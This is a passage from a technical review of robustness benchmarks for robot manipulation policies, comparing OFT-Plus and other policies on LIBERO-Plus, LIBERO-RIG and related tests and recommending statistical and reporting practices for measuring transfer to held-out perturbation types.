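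A developer can solve the problem by generating a separate validation set of new perturbations, choosing checkpoints and designs on it, and running the published test once at the end. A subset of the published test is less suitable for validation. *MiniWAM*, for example, compares designs on a fixed sample of 2,000 LIBERO-Plus variants and also reports a score on all 10,030. If those comparisons guided the final design, a fifth of the full test had already been used for selection. The score on the other 8,030 variants would be less affected, although they cover the same 40 tasks as the sample. Ide and colleagues recommend reporting the rule used to select checkpoints and settings alongside every published success rate.

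## Testing on perturbation types absent from training

An overlap audit identifies the perturbation types absent from a policy's training, and testing on those types shows whether the gains extend to them. For OFT-Plus, LIBERO-Plus includes only one clear case, the changed starting pose, and the result there depends on the baseline. LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues' benchmark of hardware changes, adds at least eight more.

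### Two policies and one ratio

The test compares two policies that start from the same weights, receive the same number of updates, and differ only in perturbation training. The tester writes down which perturbation types count as trained, then runs both policies on the same tasks with the same starting arrangements and perturbation settings. The transfer ratio is the average gain on the held-out types divided by the average gain on the trained ones.

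The two averages should appear next to the ratio, because the ratio is unreliable when the gain on the trained types is small. If the trained types gained only 2 points, a chance gain of 1 point on the held-out types would give a ratio of 0.5.

A held-out perturbation type can reveal transfer only if it lowers the success rate of the policy without perturbation training and leaves the task solvable. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.6% of ordinary LIBERO-RIG episodes and in 96.4% when the simulator adds noise to the arm's reported hand position, so no training could improve that result much. Including ten such types in the average would pull the ratio towards zero even if the policy had become much more robust to other perturbations.

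### Tasks as the unit

Suppose each policy runs 50 episodes on each of ten tasks, and perturbation training raises average success under a held-out type from 67% to 73%. If the 500 episodes were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 6-point gain would be just significant at the 5% level. But the whole gain could come from one task rising from 20% to 80% while the other nine stayed the same. The result would then be poor evidence that the training would also improve success on an eleventh task.

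A sign-flip test takes this into account. It takes the ten differences between the policies, one per task, and calculates how often their average would be at least as far from zero as the observed average if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten signs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If every task gained 6 points, only two combinations (all positive and all negative) would give an average that far from zero, so p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002. If one task gained 60 points and the rest gained nothing, every combination would, so p = 1.

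Confidence intervals also need to account for the grouping of episodes by task. Cui and colleagues draw ten tasks at random from each suite's ten, allowing repeats, and keep all 50 episodes of each drawn task together. They repeat this 5,000 times, recomputing the average success rate each time. At the middle severity, the average over 168,000 episodes has a 95% interval of 74.2% to 78.9%. Treating the episodes as independent would give 76.5% to 76.9%, about a twelfth of the width. They warn that even the wider interval may be too narrow because each suite has only ten tasks.

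### How LIBERO-RIG works

LIBERO-RIG keeps the tasks, objects, instructions and starting arrangements of LIBERO but changes the robot or its set-up along one of 11 axes, for example by bumping a camera, miscalibrating the arm or wearing down a gripper pad. Each axis has five severities. Ten axes apply to all four suites and table height applies to two, which gives 210 combinations of suite, axis and severity. Each policy runs 500 episodes per combination. Files written in advance specify the perturbation in every episode, so all policies face the same ones.

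Cui and colleagues tested nine policies. The eight that ran on all four suites had an average success rate of 93.2% in ordinary episodes. At the five severity levels, from mildest to harshest, their average success rates were 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%.

A low score is evidence against a policy only if the perturbed task is still possible, and the way to check this depends on the type of perturbation. One fault rotates every motion command, as happens when the robot misestimates the angle between its camera and arm. For this fault, the team replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added. These replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of the ordinary replay rate. The figures above 100% are noise, because each suite had only 20 replays.

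For changes to the control rate, the robot's base and the table height, a scripted controller followed the demonstrated path and reread the arm's true position at every step. It fell short of the team's threshold in 30 groups of episodes. In 29 of these groups, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its ordinary success rate on the same episodes. In the remaining group, which had the largest base displacement in the Goal suite, four policies still succeeded 20 times in total.

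The team first excluded the uncertified groups, but this raised average scores, especially for the less robust policies, so the team restored them all. Any benchmark that drops the cases its own checker can't solve can inflate scores in the same way, because a weak checker removes cases that are hard but possible.

Moving a camera can also hide an object the policy needs to see. Replays under every camera setting showed that this happens in 5.0% of the episodes on the four camera axes, and never on the wrist-camera axis. Hidden objects don't explain the large drops. With the external camera 35 degrees from its usual place in the Goal suite, every needed object stayed visible, yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23.2% of episodes, while OFT-Plus succeeded in 59.4%.

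In a pilot, a delay of 400 milliseconds before each command cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delays out of the benchmark because software that waits for the arm to settle and then requests a new plan from the policy removes the problem without changing the policy.

### OFT-Plus on eleven axes

LIBERO-RIG's OpenVLA-OFT is a single policy for all four suites, so it corresponds to OFT_m in the LIBERO-Plus comparison. It succeeded in 96.6% of ordinary episodes, and OFT-Plus succeeded in 97.0%. The success rates below are averages over all five severities.

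| Axis | Range of changes | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OFT-Plus (%) | Gain (points) | Gain at middle severity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External camera, orientation | 2° to 25° | 70.1 | 86.7 | +16.6 | +15.2 |
| External camera, position | 5° to 50° around the scene, distance up to 1.6 times | 59.0 | 78.7 | +19.7 | +28.0 |
| External camera, field of view | 2° to 18° wider or narrower | 87.4 | 92.2 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
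| Wrist-camera mount | 1° to 15°, 2 to 30 mm | 73.0 | 72.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Direction of commands | Rotated by 2° to 25° | 67.3 | 66.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Strength of commands | 5% to 50% too strong or weak | 91.0 | 91.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Control rate | 5 to 100 commands per second instead of 20 | 66.1 | 65.3 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Reported hand pose | Noise of 2 to 50 mm and 0.5° to 8° | 96.4 | 96.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
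| Robot base | Moved 1 to 15 cm, turned 2° to 25° | 58.9 | 60.8 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Table height | 1 to 10 cm up or down | 80.3 | 78.5 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Gripper pads | 5% to 25% larger or smaller | 87.2 | 87.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The three external-camera axes gained 13.7 points on average and the other eight lost 0.2, so the transfer ratio is −0.02. At the middle severity alone, the average changes are 15.0 and −0.1 points, for a ratio of −0.01. Perturbation training made OFT-Plus much better at handling a displaced external camera but produced no measurable improvement on the other eight axes.

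It isn't clear whether field of view is one of the trained types. Cui and colleagues count it as trained in one passage but name only orientation and position in another. Fei and colleagues' settings for LIBERO-Plus cover the camera's distance, position and direction but not its lens, though moving a camera back has some of the same effect as a wider lens. The choice hardly affects the ratio. If field of view counts as held out, the trained axes gained 18.2 points and the held-out axes 0.3, a ratio of 0.02.

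Four held-out axes (wrist camera, direction of commands, control rate and robot base) each lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by more than 23 points, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result either. OFT-Plus's average change on those four axes was less than 0.2 points, whereas it recovered 56% of the loss on the external-camera axes.

The paper's tables give results by suite rather than by task, so they don't allow a sign-flip test, but the pattern is similar across suites. At the middle severity, the external-camera axes gained between 10.1 points (Object) and 20.1 points (Long). The average change on the seven held-out axes available in every suite ranged from −1.6 points in Long to +1.3 in Goal. A transfer effect of about a point could still exist, since differences that small are within the noise.

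As on LIBERO-Plus, some of OFT-Plus's camera gain could in principle come from its additional updates. The flat result on the held-out axes is harder to attribute to those updates, unless they lowered performance there and the perturbed data happened to offset the loss.

LIBERO-RIG also tests the second of the five steps, a higher severity of a trained type. The LIBERO-Plus test turns the external camera in place by at most 10 degrees, and its training set uses angles 5 degrees away from those in the test. At LIBERO-RIG's harshest setting, a 25-degree twist, OFT-Plus succeeded in 65.9% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 31.1%. OFT-Plus's camera robustness therefore extends well beyond the trained angles, though not to other parts of the robot.

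### The wrist camera

Cui and colleagues summarize the result by saying that visual training failed to help with faults the cameras can't see. Their data support a broader statement, because OFT-Plus also showed no clear gain on moving the wrist camera, the robot's base or the table, all of which change what the cameras record.

The wrist camera test is the most informative because it is the closest to what OFT-Plus was trained on. Like displacing the external camera, twisting the wrist camera changes the view but not the correct arm motion. A twist of 15 degrees with a shift of 30 millimetres cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 27.1%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but OFT-Plus reached only 25.4%. Training with a displaced external camera did not help when the wrist camera was displaced instead.

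The result also counts against the explanation that OFT-Plus's camera gain comes mainly from learning to rely on the undisturbed wrist view. If it did, moving the wrist camera should lower OFT-Plus's success rate more than OpenVLA-OFT's, but OFT-Plus did only slightly worse, by 0.7 points on average. A more direct test would black out each camera in turn and compare how much each policy's success rate falls.

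### A pilot that cost more than it gained

Before finalizing the benchmark's design, Cui and colleagues tried perturbation training themselves. They replayed LIBERO demonstrations from two of the short-task suites under randomly chosen camera set-ups, then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on a mix of the replays and the original data. One version gave the replays a weight of 40%, and another gave them 30% and increased the share of long tasks.

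The pilot covered eight axes, including command delay, with ten trials per task. Each policy's score was its success rate under perturbation divided by its success rate without perturbation, averaged over the axes. The baseline scored 0.79, the version with 40% replays 0.76, and the other version about 0.71. Camera scores on Spatial and Object rose to 0.95 or more with 40% replays, but scores on faults that leave the images unchanged did not improve.

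Success on the ordinary Long tasks fell to 69% in the version with 40% replays. It recovered to 85% with more long-task data, but most of the camera gains disappeared. The team attributes the drop to a training mix that gave too little weight to long tasks, so the pilot doesn't show that perturbation training must harm other abilities. OFT-Plus kept 95.0% on the ordinary Long tasks. The pilot repeated the main finding with a separately trained policy, as camera training helped with camera perturbations but not with faults in the arm's motion.

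### OFT-Plus on a second benchmark

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also tests the same policy. The benchmark has 42 perturbation types, of which 22 are present from the start of an episode and 20 appear partway through, such as an object moving while the arm reaches for it. Its main comparison uses eight LIBERO tasks. OFT-Plus averaged 59.2% on the first group and 63.8% on the second, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for OFT_m.

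Some of these types, such as new surface textures, resemble those in the LIBERO-Plus training data, so this isn't a pure test of held-out types. Surprisingly, OFT-Plus succeeded less often than OFT_m when a camera had a fixed displacement (9.6% of episodes versus 13.8%), even though most of its gain on LIBERO-Plus came from displaced cameras.

This is probably because the benchmark displaces different cameras in different tasks. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in 65.0% of these episodes, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary version, so the displacement seems to affect the wrist view. That would fit the LIBERO-RIG result. A label such as "camera" is therefore too coarse for sorting perturbation types into trained and held out.

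The perturbation type with the largest gain shows why results need to be checked task by task. When the target container or surface started in a different place, OFT-Plus beat OFT_m by 15.8 points. About 14 of those points come from the two Object tasks, where success rose from 6.7% to 63.3%. Two tasks are too few to establish that OFT-Plus generally handles a moved basket better, especially since this is the best of 42 comparisons.

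### New tasks with familiar perturbations

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests whether robustness from fine-tuning can transfer to tasks left out of that training. It uses ten perturbation types: five kinds of change, each in a static version and a version that appears during the episode. π0.5 trained on 800 perturbed demonstrations, ten per type for each of eight tasks, and another 800 from the ordinary LIBERO data. The test used eight different tasks.

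| Change | π0.5 before (%) | π0.5 after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moved or turned | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Receiving object moved or turned | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera displaced | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Robot's joints displaced | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 |

This experiment uses the same ten perturbation types in training and in the test, so it has no held-out type and gives no transfer ratio. The eight test tasks were new only in their perturbed form, because the ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks. The experiment does show that a policy can learn to handle a perturbation on some tasks and then handle it on other tasks that it has seen only in their ordinary form.

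Obstacles account for 15.3 of the 22.2 points gained. Unlike replays, the benchmark's perturbed demonstrations can show the arm going around an obstacle, because π0.5, people and a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex coding tool) produced them by acting in the changed scenes.

The four other policies in the comparison averaged between 28.0% and 46.7%. That range excludes LingBot-VA, which learns to predict video as well as actions. Without this training, LingBot-VA averaged 64.4% over the same ten types in the benchmark's main results, including 90.6% with obstacles. The fine-tuned π0.5 averaged about 6 points higher.

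*LIBERO-Pro2.0* attributes the low camera score to the need to relearn how images relate to motions. The small number of camera displacements in training may also matter. The benchmark sets the size and direction of each perturbation separately for every task, so the eight training tasks may have covered only about eight displacements, and the test tasks used others. Running the fine-tuned policy on the benchmark's remaining 32 perturbation types would test transfer across types with little extra work.

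### Hiding parts of the image

A study that trained on one kind of image change and tested on others got much better results. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Fast-WAM, a policy that learns to predict future camera images alongside the robot's actions. They left half the training examples untouched. In the rest, they covered a random share of the image, from none to all of it, with cut-outs of natural objects and coloured patterns. The policy still had to imitate the same actions, and the test images had nothing covered.

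On 50 RoboTwin tasks, all the training demonstrations had one fixed background. Ordinary training gave 74.9% success with that background and 7.6% with unfamiliar table and wall textures. Covering parts of every camera's image raised the success rates to 80.2% and 58.1%, and all 50 tasks improved with unfamiliar textures. That improvement is therefore much larger than variation between tasks could produce, though each figure comes from a single training run.

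Ding and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on a real two-armed robot, running 30 trials of each of five tasks under each condition.

| Condition | Ordinary training (%) | Training with covered images (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 80.7 | 86.0 | +5.3 |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7 | 78.0 | +77.3 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3 | 65.3 | +64.0 |
| Low light | 10.0 | 72.7 | +62.7 |
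| Added objects | 49.3 | 56.0 | +6.7 |

Average success over the four changes rose from 15.3% to 68.0%. All five tasks improved on both tabletops and in low light. With added objects, three improved, one stayed the same, and one fell from 20 successes to 17. Five tasks are too few for a sign-flip test to reach the 5% level, since the smallest possible p is 2/32, or 0.06. The RoboTwin result and the size of the gains make chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement on the tabletops and in low light, but not for the change with added objects.

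The study doesn't include a test with covered images, so nobody can compute its transfer ratio. It does offer evidence of how the training works. The team took 100 simulated moments, changed only the textures of the table and walls, and measured how much the policy's planned actions changed. Across 13 ways of training, policies whose actions changed less tended to succeed more often with unfamiliar backgrounds (correlation −0.97).

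### Robots left out of training

In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) varied the robot's appearance instead. Their software erases the arm from each recorded image, fills in the background, simulates another robot following the same path, and pastes that robot into the image. They applied it to 16 public datasets and produced more than 4.4 million recordings with up to nine different robots.

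The simulation experiments used five tasks, with 200 demonstrations each from a Franka arm, and copies of those demonstrations showing four other arms. For each test on an unseen arm, a policy was trained on the Franka and three of the other arms, then run on the fourth. For each of the four arms, this gave substantially higher success than training on the Franka and only one other arm. In many cases it did about as well as training on copies that showed the test arm.

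They repeated the idea on real hardware with OpenVLA-OFT and π0, starting from recordings of a small WidowX arm. After training on all the added robots, the policies succeeded in 75% and 82% of 40 trials with a modified gripper that was not in the training data. The policies trained without the added robots received the same number of fine-tuning steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. The test robot was only partly new, because the gripper was mounted on a Franka arm, which was in the training data.

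By the definitions used here, another robot arm is a new instance of a trained type, because training had already varied the robot's appearance. Ji and colleagues also tested perturbation types absent from training by running the Franka policies in simulation under altered lighting and with black rectangles hiding parts of the image. Policies trained only on the original recordings succeeded much less often under these changes. Those trained with one added robot did significantly better, and those trained with several did better still.

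### What may separate the positive results from the null

| Training | Held-out change | Is the recorded motion still correct? | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus data | Wrist camera moved | Yes | −0.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus data | Commands rotated | No | −1.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus data | Robot base moved | No | +1.9 |
| Covered images | New tabletops | Yes | +77.3 and +64.0 |
| Covered images | Low light | Yes | +62.7 |
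| Covered images | Added objects | Unless one is in the way | +6.7 |

All the large gains occur on perturbations where the same arm motions still work. A policy that learns to ignore irrelevant parts of an image gets no practice in choosing different motions, which would explain why the LIBERO-Plus data didn't help when commands were rotated or the robot's base had moved.

It doesn't explain the wrist camera, where the motion also stays the same. The difference there may be between appearance and geometry. A policy can ignore the colour of a table, and so work with any table, because the colour carries no information about where the bowl is. But it needs the bowl's position in the image to work out where to reach, and when the camera moves, it has to map that position to a different place. OFT-Plus seems to have learned a new mapping for only one camera.

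Similarity between the training and test changes may also explain some of the gains. A coloured shape that covers half the table looks rather like a table of another colour, so the new tabletops may be closer to the training data than the word "held-out" suggests. The result in low light is stronger evidence of transfer, because covering parts of an image doesn't darken the rest. Similarity doesn't explain all the results, though, since added objects resemble the pasted cut-outs more than anything else in the test does, yet they gained the least. Training on covered images recovered about 21% of the loss from added objects, compared with 89% in low light.

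Both positive studies found that it matters how varied the training perturbations are. Ji and colleagues got better results with more robots. In the RoboTwin tests by Ding and colleagues, covering one camera's image at a time with varied shapes gave 53.4% success against unfamiliar backgrounds, while plain rectangles over the same range of areas gave 27.4%. But variety alone can't be enough, because the LIBERO-Plus data are also varied and produced no transfer to the wrist camera.

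No experiment so far separates these explanations, because the studies differ in policy, tasks and training method. Training OpenVLA-OFT with covered images and testing it on LIBERO-RIG would remove some of those differences. If the distinction between appearance and geometry matters, this training should change the policy's success rate little when the wrist camera moves, even if it improves the success rate much more on new tabletops.

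## Comparing policies that did and did not train on the perturbations

Most readers see a LIBERO-Plus score in a table of unrelated policies, where OFT-Plus's 79.6% appears next to zero-shot scores from policies fine-tuned only on the unperturbed tasks. A zero-shot score measures how much robustness a policy gets from its design, pretraining and ordinary demonstrations, while OFT-Plus's score mostly measures success on new instances of the perturbation types it trained on.

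Ranking both groups together hides this difference. It also encourages developers to fine-tune on the public LIBERO-Plus training set, which may be the easiest way to rank higher. A new design that makes policies more robust without such data would look less useful than it is.

### How recent papers separate the groups

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, state that they train on the standard LIBERO data and test on LIBERO-Plus without further adaptation. Their results table omits OFT-Plus. *AgenticRoboRL* includes OFT-Plus but labels it "trained on LIBERO-Plus" and bolds the best score among the other methods only. *Leap-VLA* marks the OFT-Plus row as not comparable and ranks its own policy among models "trained without LIBERO-plus data".

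Labelling a row is more informative than omitting it, because without the row a reader can't see that a policy has reached 92.8% under camera changes.

### Where the scores stand

Of the policies in the table, only OFT-Plus, in the last row, trained on LIBERO-Plus data. The pooled rate is the share of all 10,030 variants that a policy solved.

| Policy | Camera (%) | Starting pose (%) | Pooled rate (%) | Mean of the seven types (%) |
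|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E0.5* | 84.4 | 83.7 | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| π0.5 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| ABot-M0, trained for *RoboSeed* | 65.7 | 60.8 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| StarVLA-α, generalist | 52.5 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| StarVLA-α, specialist | 48.7 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 65.8 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 |
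| OFT-Plus (trained on LIBERO-Plus data) | 92.8 | 30.3 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The version of ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* uses Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. It solved 8,027 variants, or 80.03%. *E0.5*, which builds on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, solved 8,905, or 88.78%. ABot-M0 beat OFT-Plus by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, but *E0.5* beat OFT-Plus by 9.2 points. A policy can therefore score high on LIBERO-Plus without using the benchmark's training set.

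Changed starting poses account for 8.3 of the 9.2 points of that lead, weighted by the number of variants. *E0.5* succeeded on 83.7% of these variants and OFT-Plus on 30.3%. *E0.5* also scored higher on five other types, but was 8.4 points behind under camera changes. For ABot-M0, changed starting poses add 4.7 points and camera changes subtract 4.3.

These results don't show that perturbation training is useless or harmful. OFT-Plus did badly on changed starting poses, but it never trained on them, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as badly. The newer policies also differ in architecture and pretraining, and either could explain their advantage. A direct test would be to fine-tune *E0.5* or π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus data and compare its scores before and after. *E0.5* could gain at most 15.6 points under camera changes, while OFT-Plus gained 37.2 over OFT_m, so the same data would probably improve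 a stronger policy's score by less.

The amount of robot data in pretraining doesn't explain the scores well either. In *E0.5*'s comparison, the policies π0.5 and Spatial Forcing were each pretrained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and scored 84.4% and 71.1%. *E0.5* and FastWAM used none in pretraining and scored 88.8% and 52.6%. All four succeeded in more than 96% of ordinary LIBERO episodes.

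### What "zero-shot" can hide

A policy that never trained on LIBERO-Plus data may still have trained on similar changes. For example, the specialist version of StarVLA-α trained only on LIBERO, but the generalist also trained on three other benchmarks. One of them, RoboTwin 2.0, included 500 randomized demonstrations per task that vary the clutter, background, lighting and table height. Ye and colleagues describe both versions as trained on standard LIBERO data, which omits the generalist's training on the other three benchmarks.

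The generalist scored 3.5 points higher than the specialist on backgrounds and 2.0 points higher on lighting, as one might expect from the randomized data. But its largest gain was 5.2 points on sensor noise, which is not among the variations that Ye and colleagues list for RoboTwin. It also did slightly worse on layout, despite the clutter in its training data. The extra data may have helped simply by being more varied.

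In a more controlled experiment by Ye and colleagues, the pretraining data's similarity to the test mattered far more than its quantity. They pretrained StarVLA-α on different robot datasets, then fine-tuned it on 50 clean demonstrations for each RoboTwin task. Without the extra pretraining, it succeeded in 50.3% of clean episodes. Pretraining on 25,000 randomized RoboTwin demonstrations raised this to 79.7%, while pretraining instead on 232,600 recordings from a collection of other robot data lowered it to 30.2%. The RoboTwin pretraining also lowered success on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks from 53.8% to 33.3%, even with 1,000 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning.

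Pretraining without robots can also be relevant. The model inside *E0.5* had already learned to estimate depth and camera position from images, which may well help when the camera moves. A column headed "embodied pretraining" would leave this out and show only that the policy had no embodied pretraining.

Image augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, is another source of variation, and many developers use it routinely in training. *ELMO* (2026) tested a small policy called MINT-30M with and without it. Augmentation raised success from 84.4% to 90.2% on LIBERO and from 47.8% to 61.0% on LIBERO-Plus. The 13.2-point gain on LIBERO-Plus is larger than OFT-Plus's gain of about 12 points over OFT_m, though MINT-30M started from a much lower score. *ELMO* therefore separately compares its own policy, which scored 64.0% without augmentation, with the other policies that didn't use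 it.

The effect may be even larger on RoboTwin. When trained only on clean scenes, *E0.5* succeeded in 79.9% of randomized episodes with its main training recipe and in 35.0% in an ablation without augmentation. However, the two recipes may differ in other ways, and the result doesn't show how much augmentation contributed on LIBERO-Plus.

Augmentation is legitimate, and a developer who wants a robust robot should probably use it. But if it includes blur, blur is a trained type for that policy, however the table labels it. Random crops are less clear, because they shift the image somewhat like a small camera movement would, but don't change the perspective.

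When a system has several parts, each part needs its own label for whether it trained on the perturbations. *AgenticRoboRL* trains a language model with 9 billion parameters to plan a task and call a separate, frozen VLA for individual skills. The planner trained on LIBERO-PRO tasks, in which objects swap places or the goal changes. LIBERO-Plus also includes moved objects. The frozen VLA alone succeeded in 50.0% of LIBERO-PRO episodes, compared with 11.0% for π0.5, which suggests that the frozen VLA had also learned from more than the standard demonstrations.

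Tuning across many papers is the hardest influence to detect. Suppose twenty research groups each train one policy, all the designs are equally good, and training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the twenty will score about 3.7 points above their common average. If later papers copy that design, the field will be selecting for LIBERO-Plus scores even though nobody trained on the benchmark. *AgenticRoboRL* reduced its own contribution to this selection by running LIBERO-Plus only after fixing its training settings, but no single paper can correct for choices made in earlier ones.

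### Two averages under one heading

The official total is the pooled rate, and Ye and colleagues' table gives pooled rates for the older policies. Its totals for StarVLA-α, 77.8% and 79.7%, instead match the mean of the seven type scores. Weighting those scores by the number of variants gives pooled rates of 76.1% and 78.0%. The StarVLA-α generalist is 1.6 points behind OFT-Plus on the pooled rate and 1.0 point behind on the mean, although their published totals, 79.7% and 79.6%, are nearly equal.

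For most policies the mean is higher than the pooled rate, because lighting and backgrounds are the two smallest types and usually the easiest. *Leap-VLA* is an exception because it scored only 53.5% on lighting and 55.6% on backgrounds. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as *Leap-VLA* scores higher than OFT_m on the pooled rate (69.2% to 67.9%) but lower on the mean (67.9% to 69.9%).

When comparing policies, using the same average for all of them matters more than which average is chosen. Anyone can compute both averages from the seven type scores and the number of variants of each type.

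### How uncertain a total is

If a policy succeeds on a share p of n independent episodes, the 95% interval is about p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For OFT-Plus, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.796 × 0.204/10,030) = 0.0079, or about 0.8 percentage points.

The episodes aren't independent, however, because they come from only 40 tasks. If the policy's success rates on these tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 10/√40 = 1.6 points as an estimate for other tasks of the same kind. The 95% interval then extends about 3.2 points to either side, four times as far as under the simple formula. The 10 points are hypothetical but plausible, since even *Leap-VLA*'s averages for whole suites range from 58.0% to 81.0%. Resampling whole tasks, as Cui and colleagues do for LIBERO-RIG, gives an interval based on the actual results.

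Comparing two policies on the same variants removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard variant is often hard for both. *AgenticRoboRL* compared its planner before and after reinforcement learning. The later version solved 1,547 variants that the earlier one had failed and failed 999 that the earlier one had solved, a net gain of 548 variants, or 5.5 points. If variants were independent, the standard error of this gain would be 0.50 points, compared with 0.65 if the two scores were treated as unrelated. The same method works for the 40 tasks, with the standard error calculated from the spread of the per-task differences in success rate.

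Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. *ELMO* trained each method three times, and the standard errors of the LIBERO-Plus averages range from 0.2 to 1.3 points. Its own policy leads the augmented MINT-30M by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so three runs of each are too few to rule out chance. A lucky run is much less likely to explain the 9.2-point lead of *E0.5* over OFT-Plus.

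Bookkeeping errors can be small by comparison. The ABot-M0 test in *RoboSeed* left duplicate results for 101 variants, and the duplicates contradicted each other for three of them. The total is 80.01% if those three all count as failures and 80.04% if they all count as successes. Readers can see that the problem is harmless because *RoboSeed* published the counts and its rule for choosing among reruns.

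### What to report

A paper with a LIBERO-Plus score should state:

- every dataset behind the policy, including pretraining data and the data for any frozen part, and which perturbation types occur in them
- each image augmentation and its range
- how the developers chose the design and the checkpoint, and whether they looked at LIBERO-Plus scores first
- successes and attempts for each of the seven types, the pooled rate, and the name of any other average
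- the result on every variant, so that others can make paired comparisons and resample tasks
- the number of training runs and the spread between them
- the benchmark version, the exact instruction text (with or without the added perturbation parameters), the time limit, the number of motions between observations, and the rule for reruns

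## Designing perturbation tests that are hard to tune to

If the training data is disclosed, readers can tell which of a benchmark's perturbation types a policy trained on and which were held out. But if the policy trained on every type, the benchmark can't test transfer. A benchmark designer can prevent this by reserving some types, severities and combinations for the test and keeping part of the test private.

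### Choosing types by what they change

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort perturbations into three classes. A visual perturbation changes the images at the start of the task, a semantic one changes the instruction, and a behavioural one changes the motions that an expert would make. A perturbation can belong to several classes. A moved bowl, for example, is both visual and behavioural. The seven possible combinations contain 22 narrower axes. Applied to LIBERO-Plus, the definitions give this classification:

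| Perturbation type | Class | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Visual | Image augmentations |
| Sensor noise | Visual | Image augmentations |
| Background | Visual | Visual scene |
| Camera viewpoint | Visual | Viewpoint |
| Layout: added objects | Visual, and behavioural if one is in the way | Visual scene or interacting scene |
| Layout: moved target | Visual and behavioural | Object poses |
| Robot starting pose | Visual and behavioural | Not among the 22 |
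| Instruction wording | Semantic | Several |

OFT-Plus was trained on all the purely visual and semantic perturbation types but on neither of the two that always require a new motion. LIBERO-Plus also has no purely behavioural type, such as making a bowl heavier without changing how it looks. Only two of the 15 earlier projects that Gao and colleagues compare covered such hidden changes to objects.

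Holding out a whole perturbation axis is better than holding out one type within it. A policy trained on Gaussian blur could pass a test on motion blur by relying on large shapes. Passing would be little evidence that the policy can handle a moved camera, and no evidence that it can handle a moved bowl. Splitting the sensor noise types in LIBERO-Plus between training and testing carries this risk, because four of the five are blurs.

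One held-out type per class isn't enough either. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on 22 perturbation types. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its ordinary success rate under other changes to the wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. Several other policies kept more than 60% with the same distracting content.

### The precedent in image recognition

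Failing a test on a near-duplicate of a training perturbation is strong evidence against robustness, while passing one is weak evidence for it. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did no better than chance on uniform noise (a random change to every pixel), although the two look similar to people. Two other networks, trained on all the distortions except one of these noises, did well on the eight they had trained on but scored 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with more than 70% for a network that had trained on it.

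Those networks learned from scratch, whereas VLAs start from large pretrained models and may cope better. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 household tasks for a two-armed robot, tested three VLAs with blur, lighting changes and small image shifts that were absent from the supplied training data. Success rose by 3 to 4 points. The blur was mild (a width of 0.5, compared with 1 to 10 in LIBERO-Plus), so the test may have been too easy to reveal a weakness.

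Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, to photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They asked researchers not to train on these types, and to say so if they did, but allowed training with other distortions and routine augmentation, such as cropping. They also supplied four extra corruptions so that researchers could choose settings without using the test.

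Researchers seem to have mostly followed the rule as written. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) notes that its two augmentation methods share no corruption with ImageNet-C. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) says its overlap is small and mainly involves contrast, brightness and sharpness.

The rule didn't cover lookalikes, however. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on overlaid copies of images that they had shifted or otherwise distorted. None of the training used motion blur, but these networks did much better on it than an ordinary one, because overlaid shifted copies resemble a blur. The new corruptions that they designed to be unlike those in ImageNet-C show how much of several methods' gains depended on resemblance:

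| Training method | Fall in error on ImageNet-C (points) | Fall in error on new corruptions (points) | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
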